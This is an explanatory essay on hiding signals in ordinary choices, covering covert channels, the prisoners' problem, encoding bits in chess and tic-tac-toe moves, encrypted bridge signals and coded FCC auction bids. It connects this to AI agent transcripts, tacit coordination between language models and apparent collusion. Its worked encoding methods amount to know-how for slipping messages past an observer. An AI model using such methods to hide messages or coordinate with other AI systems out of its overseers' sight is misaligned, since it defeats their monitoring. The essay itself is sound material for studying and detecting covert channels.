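# Hidden signals in ordinary-looking moves and AI agent transcripts

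## What does it mean to hide a signal in an ordinary action?

Steganography means hiding the fact that anyone is sending a message. The word comes from the Greek for "covered writing", and most of the old examples involve writing. Anderson, in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, recalls the warning about Xerxes' intentions that reached the Greeks under the wax of a writing tablet. The thing that conceals the message is called its cover, and behaviour can be a cover too. A chess player may have two equally good moves, and an AI agent fixing a bug may be able to open either of two files first. An observer has no reason to care which option is chosen, so the choice can carry a message.

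Computer scientists met a version of this problem in ordinary programs. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program leaked nothing to its owner. Even if the customer blocked obvious routes such as files and messages, the program could encode data in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also vary how hard it worked the machine, and a second program could read the data from the changes in the machine's speed. Lampson called routes like the machine's speed "covert channels", which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

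### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of a hidden message comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who described it in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated cells can communicate only through messengers who work for the warden. The warden allows this because he hopes to slip in a forgery, but he insists that he be able to read every message and that they all look innocent. The prisoners accept because they have an escape to plan. Later writers named the sender Alice and the receiver Bob. In Anderson's version, the warden is called Willy, and he puts both prisoners in solitary confinement if he sees anything encrypted.

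The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on authentication, extra bits that prove who wrote a message. Simmons found that some of these bits could carry a secret message. He later wrote in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that a system with *r* bits of authentication can use *l* of them for a secret channel and keep *r* − *l* for authentication, without changing the open message. With *r* = 20 and *l* = 8, Bob receives eight secret bits, and a forger's chance of guessing a valid message rises from about one in a million to one in 4,096. The story was based on a real arms control problem. According to Anderson, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report how many missiles there were but not where they were, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly transmit the locations.

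Willy can be a passive observer, who only decides whether the behaviour contains a message, or an active one, who also alters the behaviour. *Steganography in Game Actions* (Chang and Echizen, 2024) moves the set-up from letters to agents walking through a maze, and adds a constraint on the active observer, whose interference should destroy the message without ruining the agent's route. American postal censors worked under a similar constraint in the Second World War. They deleted lovers' X's, shifted the hands of watches and reworded telegrams. Anderson tells of a censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the exact word carried a hidden message.

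Cryptographers would have Alice make a deliberately pessimistic assumption: Willy knows that she might signal through her choices and exactly how she would do it, and lacks only the key, a piece of secret information that she shares with Bob. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, traces this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. One rule was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble, so only the key should need protecting. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". The assumption is practical because Alice and Bob can replace a leaked key in a minute, while replacing a leaked method may take years.

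Anderson showed that Alice and Bob don't have to agree on that key before their arrest, though most people had assumed they did. If Alice can change one bit in every hundred of her cover without Willy noticing, she can set the parity of each hundred-bit block (whether it holds an odd or even number of ones). She encrypts her message with Bob's public key, which anybody may know, and writes the result into the parities. Willy can read the parities too, but they look random, as do those of an innocent letter. Only Bob can decrypt them, using his private key. The method fails against an active Willy, who knows where the parities are and can scramble every one.

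### A small game

A token starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three board and has to reach the top-right corner, moving one square right or one square up at a time. Every route takes four moves, so whenever the token can go either right or up, the two are equivalent moves, meaning they serve the visible goal equally well.

The token's square is the state, and a step right or up is an action. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and it may be fixed or involve chance. Alice's normal policy is to toss a fair coin whenever she can move either right or up. Once the token reaches the top row or the right-hand column, she has no choice. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one play of the game, and this game has six possible trajectories.

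Now, instead of tossing the coin, Alice wants to send 001 using the secret key 101, which she shares with Bob. She combines the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and gets 100. 1 means right and 0 means up, so she moves right, up, up. That puts the token on the top row, so the last step right is forced. Bob ignores the forced step, reads 100 from the other moves, and combines it with the key to recover 001. Willy sees the token take one of the six usual routes. Even if he knows the method and writes down 100, each of the eight possible keys would turn it into a different message, and he has no reason to prefer any of them. If Alice picked the key at random and never uses it again, her moves are as random as coin tosses.

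For an AI agent, the transcript is what needs inspecting. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. Anthropic uses "trajectory" as a synonym, but distinguishing the two is useful here. If a language model played the board game, the trajectory would contain its four moves, while the transcript would also contain every sentence it wrote about them. The model has far more options when writing a sentence than when choosing whether to step right or up.

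### Counting the bits

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) measures information in bits. If a sender picks freely among *n* equally likely options, the choice carries log₂ *n* bits. A choice among four equally good moves carries 2 bits, since two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the move. A forced move carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Options are seldom equally likely, and for the general case Shannon defined entropy,

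*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability of option *i*. Entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ *n*, when all *n* are equally likely. A player who takes a favourite move 70 per cent of the time and each of three others 10 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 1.36 bits instead of 2. The player has as many moves as before but less uncertainty for a message to occupy, because a signal that used all four moves equally often would clash with the habit.

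Capacity is the number of bits that a choice, a game or a transcript can carry reliably. Shannon's simplest example is a teletype with 32 symbols, where any sequence is allowed and each symbol carries 5 bits. On the little board, the same counting gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits a game, if Alice uses all six routes equally often. But when she tosses a coin to choose her steps, some routes come up more often than others. She goes right, right, up, up in one game out of four, because after two steps right both remaining steps must be up. Up, up, right, right is just as common, and each of the other four routes comes up in one game out of eight. The entropy of those frequencies is exactly 2.5 bits. To gain the remaining 0.08 of a bit, Alice has to change how often she takes each route, and a warden who keeps count will eventually notice.

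Real agents differ considerably in how much their actions vary. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) computed the entropy of the steps that nine coding agents took while repairing software. Eight had entropies between 3.71 and 5.76 bits, and the ninth, which ran a fixed pipeline called Agentless, had an entropy of 0.00. These numbers measure variety over whole runs, so they overstate the room for a message. An agent that always reads a file, then edits it, then runs the tests takes three different actions but never has a choice about which comes next. The room for a message depends on the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the state. Shannon's results imply that this uncertainty is never larger than the entropy pooled over whole runs, and it is usually smaller.

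### What a hidden signal is not

Encryption scrambles a message's content but doesn't hide that the message exists, which is often the damaging part. In Anderson's example, a soldier who exchanges enciphered messages with a hostile government looks suspicious even if nobody can read them. Encryption and steganography work well together, though, and Alice used both on the board. She encrypted the message by combining it with the key, and hid it by walking the token.

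A public convention hides nothing either. When a chess player tips over the king to resign, everyone in the room understands the gesture. Whether a signal is hidden depends on whether Willy can tell, without the key, that somebody is using the code. It can't depend on whether he has heard of the code, because Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that he has heard of every code.

Ordinary actions can also identify a person or program that isn't sending a signal. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, trained a neural network to recognise chess players by their moves. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, it identified the player from thousands of candidates with 98 per cent accuracy. AI agents are recognisable in much the same way. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, had 14 language models browse shopping and reference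 sites while a script on each page logged their clicks, scrolls and pauses. A classifier then identified the model from those logs. Its F1 score, which balances misses against false alarms, was 96 per cent for the most recognisable model and 45 per cent for the least, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

None of these players or models was sending a message. The test for a signal is whether the behaviour changes when the message changes, and a habit does not. Habits can still be used to send messages. In Chang and Echizen's maze, Alice has several agents, each trained to reach the exit by a recognisable route, and she sends a symbol by choosing which agent walks. Bob reads the symbol by identifying the agent. With eight agents that he never confuses, each walk would carry 3 bits.

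The last case related to hidden signals is matching answers without communication. If two people who cannot communicate try to name the same number from 1 to 100, blind guessing succeeds one time in a hundred. People do much better because 1, 50 and 100 stand out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such answers focal points. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind. The models often coordinated as well as people or better, but did worse where the obvious answer depended on culture. Models also give matching answers when they aren't asked to coordinate. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

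No information has passed between the two models, though an onlooker could easily take their matching behaviour for collusion. If only one of them were given a new fact, the other's answers would not change. Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a hidden channel. Better evidence would be one agent's behaviour changing with information that only the other agent had, when the other agent's visible actions were the only link between them.

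### Four conditions

To hide a signal in an action, the sender needs more than one acceptable action to choose from, a code the receiver also knows, behaviour that looks normal, and some way for the signal to survive interference. Chang and Echizen evaluate their maze on similar criteria: distortion (how much the message worsens the route), capacity, secrecy and robustness. They can assume a shared code because Alice and Bob train identical agents from the same settings and random seeds, which serve as their shared key.

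Removing all room for a hidden signal is hard. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. The code used to hide a signal can be very simple. In one of Anderson's schemes, Alice writes an ordinary letter while a program uses a shared key to compute one bit from each sentence and beeps if it isn't the bit she wants to send. It beeps for about half the sentences, and she rewords each of those until the beeping stops. Bob runs the same computation on the letter to recover the hidden message.

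A hidden signal has to look normal statistically as well as in each message. Alice can safely write "is able to" instead of "can" in any one sentence, but if she does it often enough to shift the usual proportion of the two, Willy can detect the change by counting. The more of her letters he collects, the better he knows her habits, and the less she can safely alter in each letter. An agent that produces thousands of transcripts faces the same problem, unless its signal leaves the probability of every action unchanged.

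Willy could destroy the message simply by letting Alice's token set off and then steering it along a different route of the same length. The token would still arrive on time. If he garbles only some of the moves, Alice can repeat the message or add error correction. Lampson pointed out that a noisy channel still carries information reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the sender has some effect on it.

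Measures that help with one condition can hurt another, as Anderson's use of parities shows. Suppose 60 per cent of the bits in a cover are ones, which is 10 percentage points from an even split. If Alice writes each secret bit directly into a single position, the secret bits should also be 60 per cent ones, and those of a random-looking message will not be. If she uses the parity of two positions instead, the cover's parities are only 2 points from an even split, and with three positions they are 0.4 points from it. Larger groups therefore suit a random-looking message better, and they also let Alice change whichever position is least noticeable. But if Willy flips one bit in twenty at random, he corrupts 5 per cent of the secret bits stored in single positions, about 14 per cent of those spread over three, and about a third of those spread over ten.

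## How much information can the moves of a board game carry?

Alice's token never had more than two possible steps. Most board games offer many more moves, and *Steganography in games* (Hernandez-Castro, Blasco-Lopez and colleagues, 2006) describes a general way to send messages with them in chess, backgammon or Go. A search program ranks every available move from best to worst. To send the number *i*, the player makes the *i*-th move on the list. The receiver runs the same program on the same position and finds the move's number on the list. The researchers' Go prototype, StegoGo, encoded 3 bits at a time, according to *Judge Dee and Go Steganography* (Shotwell, 2010).

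Ou and Chen (2014) point out in *A steganographic method based on tetris games* that because the message determines which move the player makes, the player can't always make the best one, and the game may look abnormal. The remedy is to discard the worse moves first and number only those that are equally good.

### One position, sent and read

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that you can find the equivalent moves by hand. If neither player makes a mistake, the game is a draw, so any two moves that keep the draw are equally good. Suppose Alice plays O against a stranger, who plays X and opens in the centre. If she answers on an edge, X can force a win, but all four corners are safe. She numbers the corners in reading order: top left is 00, top right is 01, bottom left is 10 and bottom right is 11.

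Alice wants to send 101. The first two digits are 10, so she takes the bottom-left corner. X takes the top-right one. Now only the two remaining corners are safe, because after any other move X can make two threats at once. Top left stands for 0 and bottom right for 1, so she takes the bottom right to send the last digit. X has to block the bottom row, and that move also threatens to complete the middle column. Alice has to block it, so her move carries no information.

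Bob needs only a record of the game. He sets up the position after X's opening, finds the same four safe corners and sees that Alice took the third, which gives him the bits 10. In the next position he finds two safe corners, sees that she took the second, and adds a 1. The stranger doesn't have to know about the message, but the stranger's moves affect how much Alice can send. If X had opened in a corner, the centre would have been her only safe reply, and her first move would have carried no bits.

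### What perfect play leaves over

*Covert Channels in Combinatorial Games* (Ritchey and Rego, 2012) measures how much information a whole game of tic-tac-toe can carry. Its framework covers any combinatorial game, meaning one with two players, no hidden information and no chance. A passive observer has a rule about which moves look suspicious, and the player signals using the other moves. A 2013 poster by Ritchey and Rego, with the same title, gives the mean capacity under three such rules.

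| What makes the observer suspicious | X, bits per game | O, bits per game |
|---|---|---|
| A blunder | 7.455 | 6.650 |
| Any move that is not optimal | 7.489 | 4.326 |
| A degree of optimality outside set bounds | 7.644 | 5.429 |

One letter of ordinary computer text takes 8 bits, so X can send almost a letter per game. O can send less, and loses about a third of its capacity when the observer accepts only optimal moves. Most of that loss probably comes from O's first reply. If any move that preserves the draw counts as optimal, X can still open on any of the nine squares, so its first move can carry 3.17 bits. O has one safe reply to a corner opening and four to a centre or edge opening. If X opens at random, O's first move can carry 1.11 bits on average, compared with 3 bits when O can use all eight free squares.

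X's mean rises slightly under the stricter rule, even though a stricter rule can't add moves to the list in any one position. The rule does change which positions come up. Careful players also fill the board more often than careless ones, which gives them more turns, and that may explain the rise.

Ritchey and Rego found that the capacity doesn't fall to zero even when the observer enforces perfect play. Several moves can be equally good, so closing the channel would also require someone to dictate which of them the player makes. Their *Detecting Tic-Tac-Stego* found, from 18,990 human moves, that people don't play tic-tac-toe optimally, so perfect play can itself attract attention. An observer who knows this has a reason to use the third rule.

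Ritchey and Rego concluded that a passive observer could not tell games with a message from games without one. Their conclusion holds for an observer who applies rules like these. Willy could instead compare the moves with a model of how people play. Ritchey and Rego had no such model in 2013, though their poster lists the idea with the comment "We're working on it!"

Larger boards can carry far more information, at least if players are free to make any legal move. One formula on the poster applies to Dots, in which players take turns joining neighbouring dots and try to complete boxes. A grid of ten dots by ten has 180 possible lines, so the first move is a choice among 180, the second among 179, and so on. Rounding each choice down to whole bits and splitting the total between the two players gives 506 bits each.

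### A chess game that spells "JS"

The chess encoder that Stanley (2018) describes in *Hiding messages in chess games* can play any legal move that doesn't end the game, regardless of how good the move is. Because the number of legal moves changes from turn to turn, Stanley converts the whole message into one large number. For example, the letters "JS", with a marker in front, become 86,858. At each turn, the encoder divides this number by the number of moves available. The remainder gives the move's position in an alphabetical list, counting from zero, and the quotient is carried to the next turn.

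| Turn | Legal moves | Number to encode | Remainder | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's first | 20 | 86,858 | 18 | h3 |
| Black's first | 20 | 4,342 | 2 | Nf6 |
| White's second | 19 | 217 | 8 | c3 |
| Black's second | 22 | 11 | 11 | b6 |

Nothing is left to encode after Black's second move, so White resigns. The receiver works backwards from the last move, calculating 11 × 19 + 8 = 217, then 217 × 20 + 2 = 4,342, and finally 4,342 × 20 + 18 = 86,858.

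This gives about 4 bits per ply (one turn by one player). Long messages average fewer bits per ply because few legal moves remain once most of the pieces have been captured. *High-Capacity Steganographic Encoding Using Legal Chess PGN with Authenticated Encryption* (2026) describes a more recent encoder that encrypts the message first and achieves 4.3 bits per ply.

Any chess player would find the games ridiculous. When Stanley encoded "Hello, world!", Black's bishop took a knight on the third move and attacked White's queen. White ignored the bishop for three moves, and Black did not take the queen. White then captured the bishop and resigned a few moves later, with material level, because the message had ended.

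Stanley suggested allowing only moves that a chess engine doesn't rate as blunders. His online tool, *Chess Steganography*, has a mode that does this with a small engine called p4wn. The games look less suspicious but take longer, since each move has fewer alternatives. The player still passes up every checkmate, despite making otherwise sensible moves, because the encoder can't let the game end before the message does.

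In these games, one author picks the moves for both sides. A companion tool, *One-sided Chess Steganography*, encodes the message in one player's moves only, so the opponent can be a stranger. Each full move then carries half as much information, and the games are about twice as long. Stanley imagined a sender playing on the chess site Lichess from a public account that the receiver checks from time to time. If the stranger checkmates the sender before the message is complete, the sender starts another game.

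### Paying for bits with playing strength

Besides weeding out blunders, an engine can rank the moves used to encode a message. In Milan's *Concept for a secret communication system* (2012), both correspondents use the same ranking, and each move stands for a binary digit. If ten ranked moves were always available, each could stand for a decimal digit. A longer list lets each move carry more information, but the player has to make worse moves.

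Engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Suppose the eight best moves in some position score 30, 28, 25, 21, 10, 0, −20 and −54. Alice encrypts her message, so its digits look random and she uses every move on her list equally often.

| Moves on the list | Bits sent | Average loss (centipawns) | Worst loss (centipawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
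| 4 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 3 | 25 | 84 |

The scores are invented, but the pattern is general. Each extra bit doubles the length of the list, and the added moves all rank below those already on it. Here the first bit lowers the score by 1 centipawn, the second by 3 more and the third by 21 more.

Stockfish, a leading chess engine, scales its evaluations so that a player who is 100 centipawns ahead has a 50 per cent chance of beating an equally strong opponent, according to its official guide. If Alice's losses simply added up, which is only roughly true, she would be that far behind after four moves at 3 bits each, having sent 12 bits. At 2 bits each, it would take 25 moves, and she would have sent 50 bits.

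In real games, the length of the list would change from move to move. When the opponent has just taken Alice's queen and she can take the opponent's queen in return, no other move comes close, so she sends nothing. In quiet positions, she may have several moves within a few centipawns of each other. For example, in the TalkChess thread *stockfish different evaluation values* (2018), a user called tissatussa ran Stockfish twice on one position and got two different best moves, scored at −52 and −50.

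*Generative Steganography Based on the Construction of Chinese Chess Record* (2025) reports the most thorough test of an encoder that uses an engine. The engine, modelled on AlphaZero, learns by playing against itself and gives each legal move a probability. If the top move has a probability of at least 80 per cent, the encoder plays it and hides nothing. If the top move is between 30 and 80 per cent, the encoder drops every move below 1 per cent. If no move reaches 30 per cent, it drops only the moves with zero probability. In the last two cases, it then numbers the remaining moves from most to least probable and uses the next few bits of the message to choose one.

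When both sides' moves carried data, a game hid 413 bits on average, at 2 to 5 bits per move. Hiding fewer bits would have allowed better play. The researchers measured how much each move lowered the program's estimate of the result, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and accepted any set-up in which the average drop was less than 0.2. An average drop near that limit is about a tenth of the scale per move, which a strong player might well notice.

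Their evidence that nobody would notice the messages is weaker than it looks. They trained two image-analysis networks on pictures of games with and without messages, and both did no better than guessing. That result was to be expected however strange the moves were, because the message was in the moves and left no trace in the pixels. The encoder also changes how often the program makes each move. If four moves remain and the message looks random, the encoder will choose each of them a quarter of the time, even one that the program would normally make one time in twenty.

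The researchers say that a nearly perfect program, almost certain of the best move every time, would have a capacity of zero. This is compatible with what Ritchey and Rego found in tic-tac-toe, because a program that plays perfectly can be completely predictable, always taking the top-left corner, even though the other corners are just as good. Chess may be similar. According to the Stockfish guide, games between top engines from balanced openings almost always end in a draw, which suggests that many positions contain several moves that keep the draw, even if an engine always plays the same one.

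### When engines repeat themselves

A signal is easier to hide in the moves of a player whose choices already vary. Chess engines vary less than people do, and whether they vary at all depends on their setup. In the chess.com thread *Stockfish giving deterministic results*, one user posted what they called the only game that Stockfish 11 would ever play against itself.

In the TalkChess forum thread *Stockfish randomicity* (amchess, 2023), members explain why the engine doesn't always choose the same move. A search on a single processor thread repeats exactly if nothing changes, but a search on several threads does not, because the threads share results and their timing differs from run to run. Stockfish also has code that picks among candidate moves partly at random, but it runs only when a user asks for a weaker opponent.

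Even the repeatable kind of search depends on the engine's settings. A forum member called syzygy described it as "a kind of fake determinism", because changing the size of the engine's memory table is enough to produce different moves. Changing the number of candidate moves on display can also change the engine's choice. In a Lichess thread, *why does stockfish say 1g3 is the best opening for white*, a user found that the engine preferred the Réti opening for White when showing one or two lines of play, 1.c4 with three lines, and 1.g3 with four or five.

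This is a problem for Alice and Bob, who must both arrive at the same list of good moves. If Bob's engine finds five where Alice's found four, he will read the wrong digits. They can prevent this by using the same version, settings and number of positions to search, and by running the engine on one thread. But if Willy knows Alice's engine runs that way, he can run it too, and any move that isn't the engine's first choice will give her away. If he believes it runs on several threads, he will expect some variation, so playing either of two nearly equal moves won't look odd.

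He could still measure how much variation to expect. Connor McMonigle, another member of the forum, pointed out that slightly changing the starting conditions and repeating the search millions of times would show how often Stockfish makes each move. Those frequencies are the engine's policy in practice, and Alice's moves would have to match them. Ou and Chen avoided this difficulty by hiding the message in the order of the falling pieces in Tetris instead of in the player's moves. An ordinary game also draws those pieces at random from seven shapes.

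No known study shows a chess engine signalling on its own. A person designed the code in all of these encoders, and also in the Connect-4 programs that Murdoch and Zieliński describe in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*. Those programs recognised each other by moves from a shared pseudorandom sequence.

### Identifying a player from the moves

Human players give away information unintentionally. McIlroy-Young and colleagues identified players with 98 per cent accuracy, helped a lot by openings, which many people memorise and repeat. A much cruder method that used only five opening moves per game was right 93 per cent of the time. A more telling test left out the first 15 moves of every game, so the network had to rely on positions that the players had mostly not prepared for. It still picked the right player out of 2,844 candidates in 86 per cent of cases, while the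 crude method, given the next five moves instead, was right in 24 per cent.

The network was even more accurate, at 93 per cent, among players with similar ratings, so it wasn't merely sorting players by strength. It identified 54 per cent of players from a larger pool of 41,184. Among top players its accuracy was only about 31 per cent, but it had trained on amateurs, and guessing would have been right less than once in a thousand tries.

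Identifying one of 2,844 equally likely players takes 11.5 bits. Fano's inequality, a standard bound from information theory, implies that 100 games supplied at least 9 of those bits, even allowing for the network's mistakes. That is about a tenth of a bit per game, while Stanley's encoder sends about 4 bits per turn. But players reveal this information without using a code or cooperating with anyone, and it could link a player's anonymous account to a public one.

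A player who wants to keep a second account anonymous can disguise it to some extent by using different openings. McIlroy-Young and colleagues split individual players' games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn. On average, the network placed one person's two sets as far apart as it placed two different people. This effect is a danger for Alice, because her games may stop looking like her own if her messages determine her openings.

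## How have people signalled through legal bids, cards and chess moves?

The rules of bridge let partners send each other messages through ordinary bids and cards, and partners do so in every game. Four players form two partnerships and get 13 cards each. They start with an auction, in which players bid by promising to win a certain number of tricks, usually with a certain suit as trumps. The side that bids highest has to win the tricks it promised. One of its members, the declarer, plays both partners' hands, and the two opponents are the defenders. A defender plays the first card, called the opening lead, before the declarer's partner lays the other hand, called the dummy, face up on the table.

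There are about 635 billion possible bridge hands, so describing one exactly takes about 39 bits, and partners have only a few bids. They convey more with those bids by agreeing on conventions, special meanings that may be unrelated to the suit a bid names. The World Bridge Federation's policy (2023) allows such a meaning only if opponents are likely to understand it or the partnership discloses it. Murdoch and Zieliński explain that if an opponent asks what a bid means, the bidder's partner must answer truthfully.

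### A key made of cards

The mathematician Peter Winkler realised that bridge partners could disclose everything they had agreed and still keep a message private. He wrote about this for cryptographers in *The Advent of Cryptology in the Game of Bridge* (1983), and for players in a magazine series, *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence*. Players have to explain their agreements, but not what they can work out from their own cards. If you hold three aces and your partner's bid shows one, you know which ace it is and don't have to tell anyone.

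Winkler's smallest example uses only the king, queen and jack of spades. Alice, Bob and Willy hold one card each, and Alice wants to answer a yes-or-no question from Bob while Willy listens. If Willy reveals that he has the jack, Alice can announce that the answer is yes if she has the king and no if she has the queen. Bob can tell from his own card which one she has, so he learns the answer, but Willy doesn't.

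If Willy reveals nothing, Alice and Bob can try to make a key. Alice, who has the king, guesses that Bob has the queen and announces that she has one of those two cards. If Bob says he has the other, they have their key. If he has the jack, he says so and they give up. Her guess is right half the time.

Winkler's *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, a short story about a bridge club full of codebreakers, uses a complete deal to show how such signalling works in bridge.

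| | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | A K 6 4 | 10 6 5 | K Q 6 4 | 7 6 |
| East | Q 10 8 7 2 | A Q J 3 2 | A | J 10 |
| North | J 9 3 | 9 | 10 9 8 2 | A K 8 4 3 |
| South | 5 | K 8 7 4 | J 7 5 3 | Q 9 5 2 |

East opened the bidding with one spade. West replied three no-trumps, which by convention accepted spades as trumps and promised two of the top three spades. East then bid four diamonds to ask whether West had a control in a particular suit, meaning a holding such as the ace or king that would stop the opponents from winning the first two tricks in it. The suit was diamonds if East had the ace of spades, hearts if East had the king of spades, and clubs if East had the queen of spades. West bid four spades, which meant that West had no control in that suit.

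West could see the ace and king of spades, so East had to be asking about clubs. East now knew that the defenders could win two club tricks straight away. Bidding for 12 tricks would have been too risky, so the pair stopped at four spades, a contract for ten.

South asked about the bids, and East explained the convention in full. The five was the only spade South could see, so South still couldn't tell which of the three suits was weak. South led the spade, and East won 12 tricks. A club lead would have given the defenders the first two tricks, because North had the ace and king. South saw which top spades West had when West's hand went down as the dummy, but that was of little use after the lead.

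The convention follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but its key has only three possible values, so a blind guess is right one time in three. Winkler admits that such techniques are "helpless against good guessers". They also use up bids, which are scarce, so he suggests making a key only when the same bids help the partners find a good contract. The bids in this example do help, because a pair considering a bid for 12 tricks needs to know about its top trumps anyway.

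Winkler's convention is encryption rather than steganography. South knew that West had answered a question, but not what the question was.

### What the bridge authorities did

Defenders can encrypt their cards too. In the forum thread *Encrypted Signals*, a player called EricK (2012) gives a simple method. A defender with an even number of trumps leads the fourth-highest card of a suit, and one with an odd number leads the third- or fifth-highest. To read the lead correctly, you have to know which rule the leader followed.

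Suppose the bidding has shown that the declarer has exactly six trumps, and the dummy turns out to have two, which leaves five for the defenders. If the leader's partner has two of them, the leader must have three, so the partner knows which rule applies. The declarer also knows that the defenders have five trumps, but not which defender has the even number, and may not find out until several rounds of trumps have been played.

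The World Bridge Federation's *WBF Systems Policy 2000* bans defenders from using signals whose message is hidden from the declarer by "some key available only to the defenders". According to Bridge Club Live's *Permitted Leads, Signals and Discards*, nearly every bridge authority has a similar ban. The federation's clause concerns the defenders' cards, so it doesn't cover an encrypted bid like East's.

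The American Contract Bridge League (ACBL, 2025) defines an encrypted signal more narrowly, as one in which the order of the cards depends on information that only the defenders have. Suppose a high card followed by a low one normally means that a defender likes a suit. The defenders may not use a private fact to decide whether to reverse that meaning, but they may use one to decide whether the cards show how much they like the suit or how many cards they have in it. The declarer might then see the cards without knowing which of the two they show, which was South's difficulty too.

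In events limited to less experienced players, the ACBL also restricts the code itself. After the opening lead and the first discard, signals may rely only on whether a player's cards go from high to low or from low to high, so partners can't give the two, the four and the six separate meanings. The ACBL can also stop a pair from using a method that makes them play at an uneven pace, since a pause can carry information. Where a player puts a card down could be a signal too, and Murdoch and Zieliński say this is why bridge tournaments have such complex physical arrangements.

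### Prices that named a city

Companies in the American spectrum auctions of the 1990s used a code that anybody could read. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was selling licences to use radio frequencies for mobile phone services. One auction, which ran from August 1996 to January 1997, offered three licences, called D, E and F, in each of 493 numbered local markets. Companies could bid on any of the 1,479 licences in each round, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name. The auction ended when a round had no new bids.

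In the FCC spectrum auctions, two companies that wanted the same two licences could save money by taking one each, but antitrust law forbade them to agree on this. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some companies proposed it through their bids. Bids were often in the millions but could be any whole number of dollars, so a company could put a market's number in the last three digits. Those digits had a thousand possible values, enough to carry almost 10 bits, and choosing them added at most $999 to the price.

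The Department of Justice's court filings in *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) describe an auction in which Mercury and High Plains both wanted the F licence for Lubbock, Texas (market 264). High Plains had also held the highest bid for Amarillo (market 013) since round 68.

| Round | Bidder | Licence | Bid | Market named in Mercury's last digits |
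|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,250,100 | |
| 117 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,375,013 | Amarillo |
| 118 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,513,100 | |
| 119 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,664,000 | |
| 120 | High Plains | Lubbock | $1,830,101 | |
| 121 | Mercury | Amarillo | $1,615,264 | Lubbock |
| 122 | High Plains | Amarillo | $1,777,101 | |
| 123 | Mercury | Lubbock | $1,922,013 | Amarillo |
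| 124 | High Plains | Lubbock | $2,114,100 | |
| 125 | Mercury | Amarillo | $1,866,264 | Lubbock |
| 126 | High Plains | Amarillo | $2,053,100 | |
| 127 | Mercury | Lubbock | $2,326,013 | Amarillo |

The department read Mercury's bid in round 117 as a threat to bid for Amarillo unless High Plains gave up Lubbock. Mercury carried out the threat in round 121, and High Plains had to pay more to get Amarillo back. After round 127 neither company bid on either licence again, so each kept one. High Plains later paid $2.38 million for another Lubbock licence, without the small-company discounts that applied to the F licence. Cramton and Schwartz estimated from this price that High Plains might have bid up to about $4.76 million for the licence it gave up.

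High Plains's own bids ended in 100 and 101, which are also market numbers, but the department did not attribute any meaning to them. Many endings were innocent. Cramton and Schwartz counted 1,551 bids that ended in 1 and thought most of the bidders were probably trying to beat a rival by a dollar, not pointing to market 001 (Aberdeen, South Dakota). NorthCoast, another bidder, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature.

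In another case, the company 21st Century wanted Indianapolis, market 204, so it bid on two licences that Mercury held, Baton Rouge and Biloxi, with prices ending in 204. Mercury won both back in the next round with bids that also ended in 204, and stopped bidding for Indianapolis. The department took the repeated digits as proof that Mercury had understood. The companies didn't need to agree on a code in advance because the FCC had already numbered the markets.

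### Who signalled, and what they won

To measure how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for signs of retaliation. It looked for bids a company made in a market where it had shown no recent interest, just after the holder of that licence had outbid it elsewhere. The program found 559 candidates from round 40 on. The researchers checked these by hand, searched separately for codes throughout the auction, and identified 37 episodes of signalling in total.

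Companies used market numbers as a code in 23 of these episodes and got the licence they wanted in 12. In the other 14 they retaliated without a code and got it in 7. The code seems to have made little difference to the success rate, though Cramton and Schwartz had left out the most ambiguous cases without codes. AT&T used a market number early in the auction and then switched to retaliating without one. The researchers suspected that the company had too much to lose by attracting the FCC's attention.

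Only six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly, but they won 476 licences, which covered about 40 per cent of the available spectrum when weighted by population. On the D and E licences, they paid $2.52 for each person in the area covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. Part of that gap comes from Sprint, which didn't signal and paid $6.16. Without Sprint, the bidders that didn't signal regularly paid $3.58. After allowing for Sprint and for differences between markets, the researchers estimated that bidders that signalled paid $3.06 and those that didn't paid $4.41.

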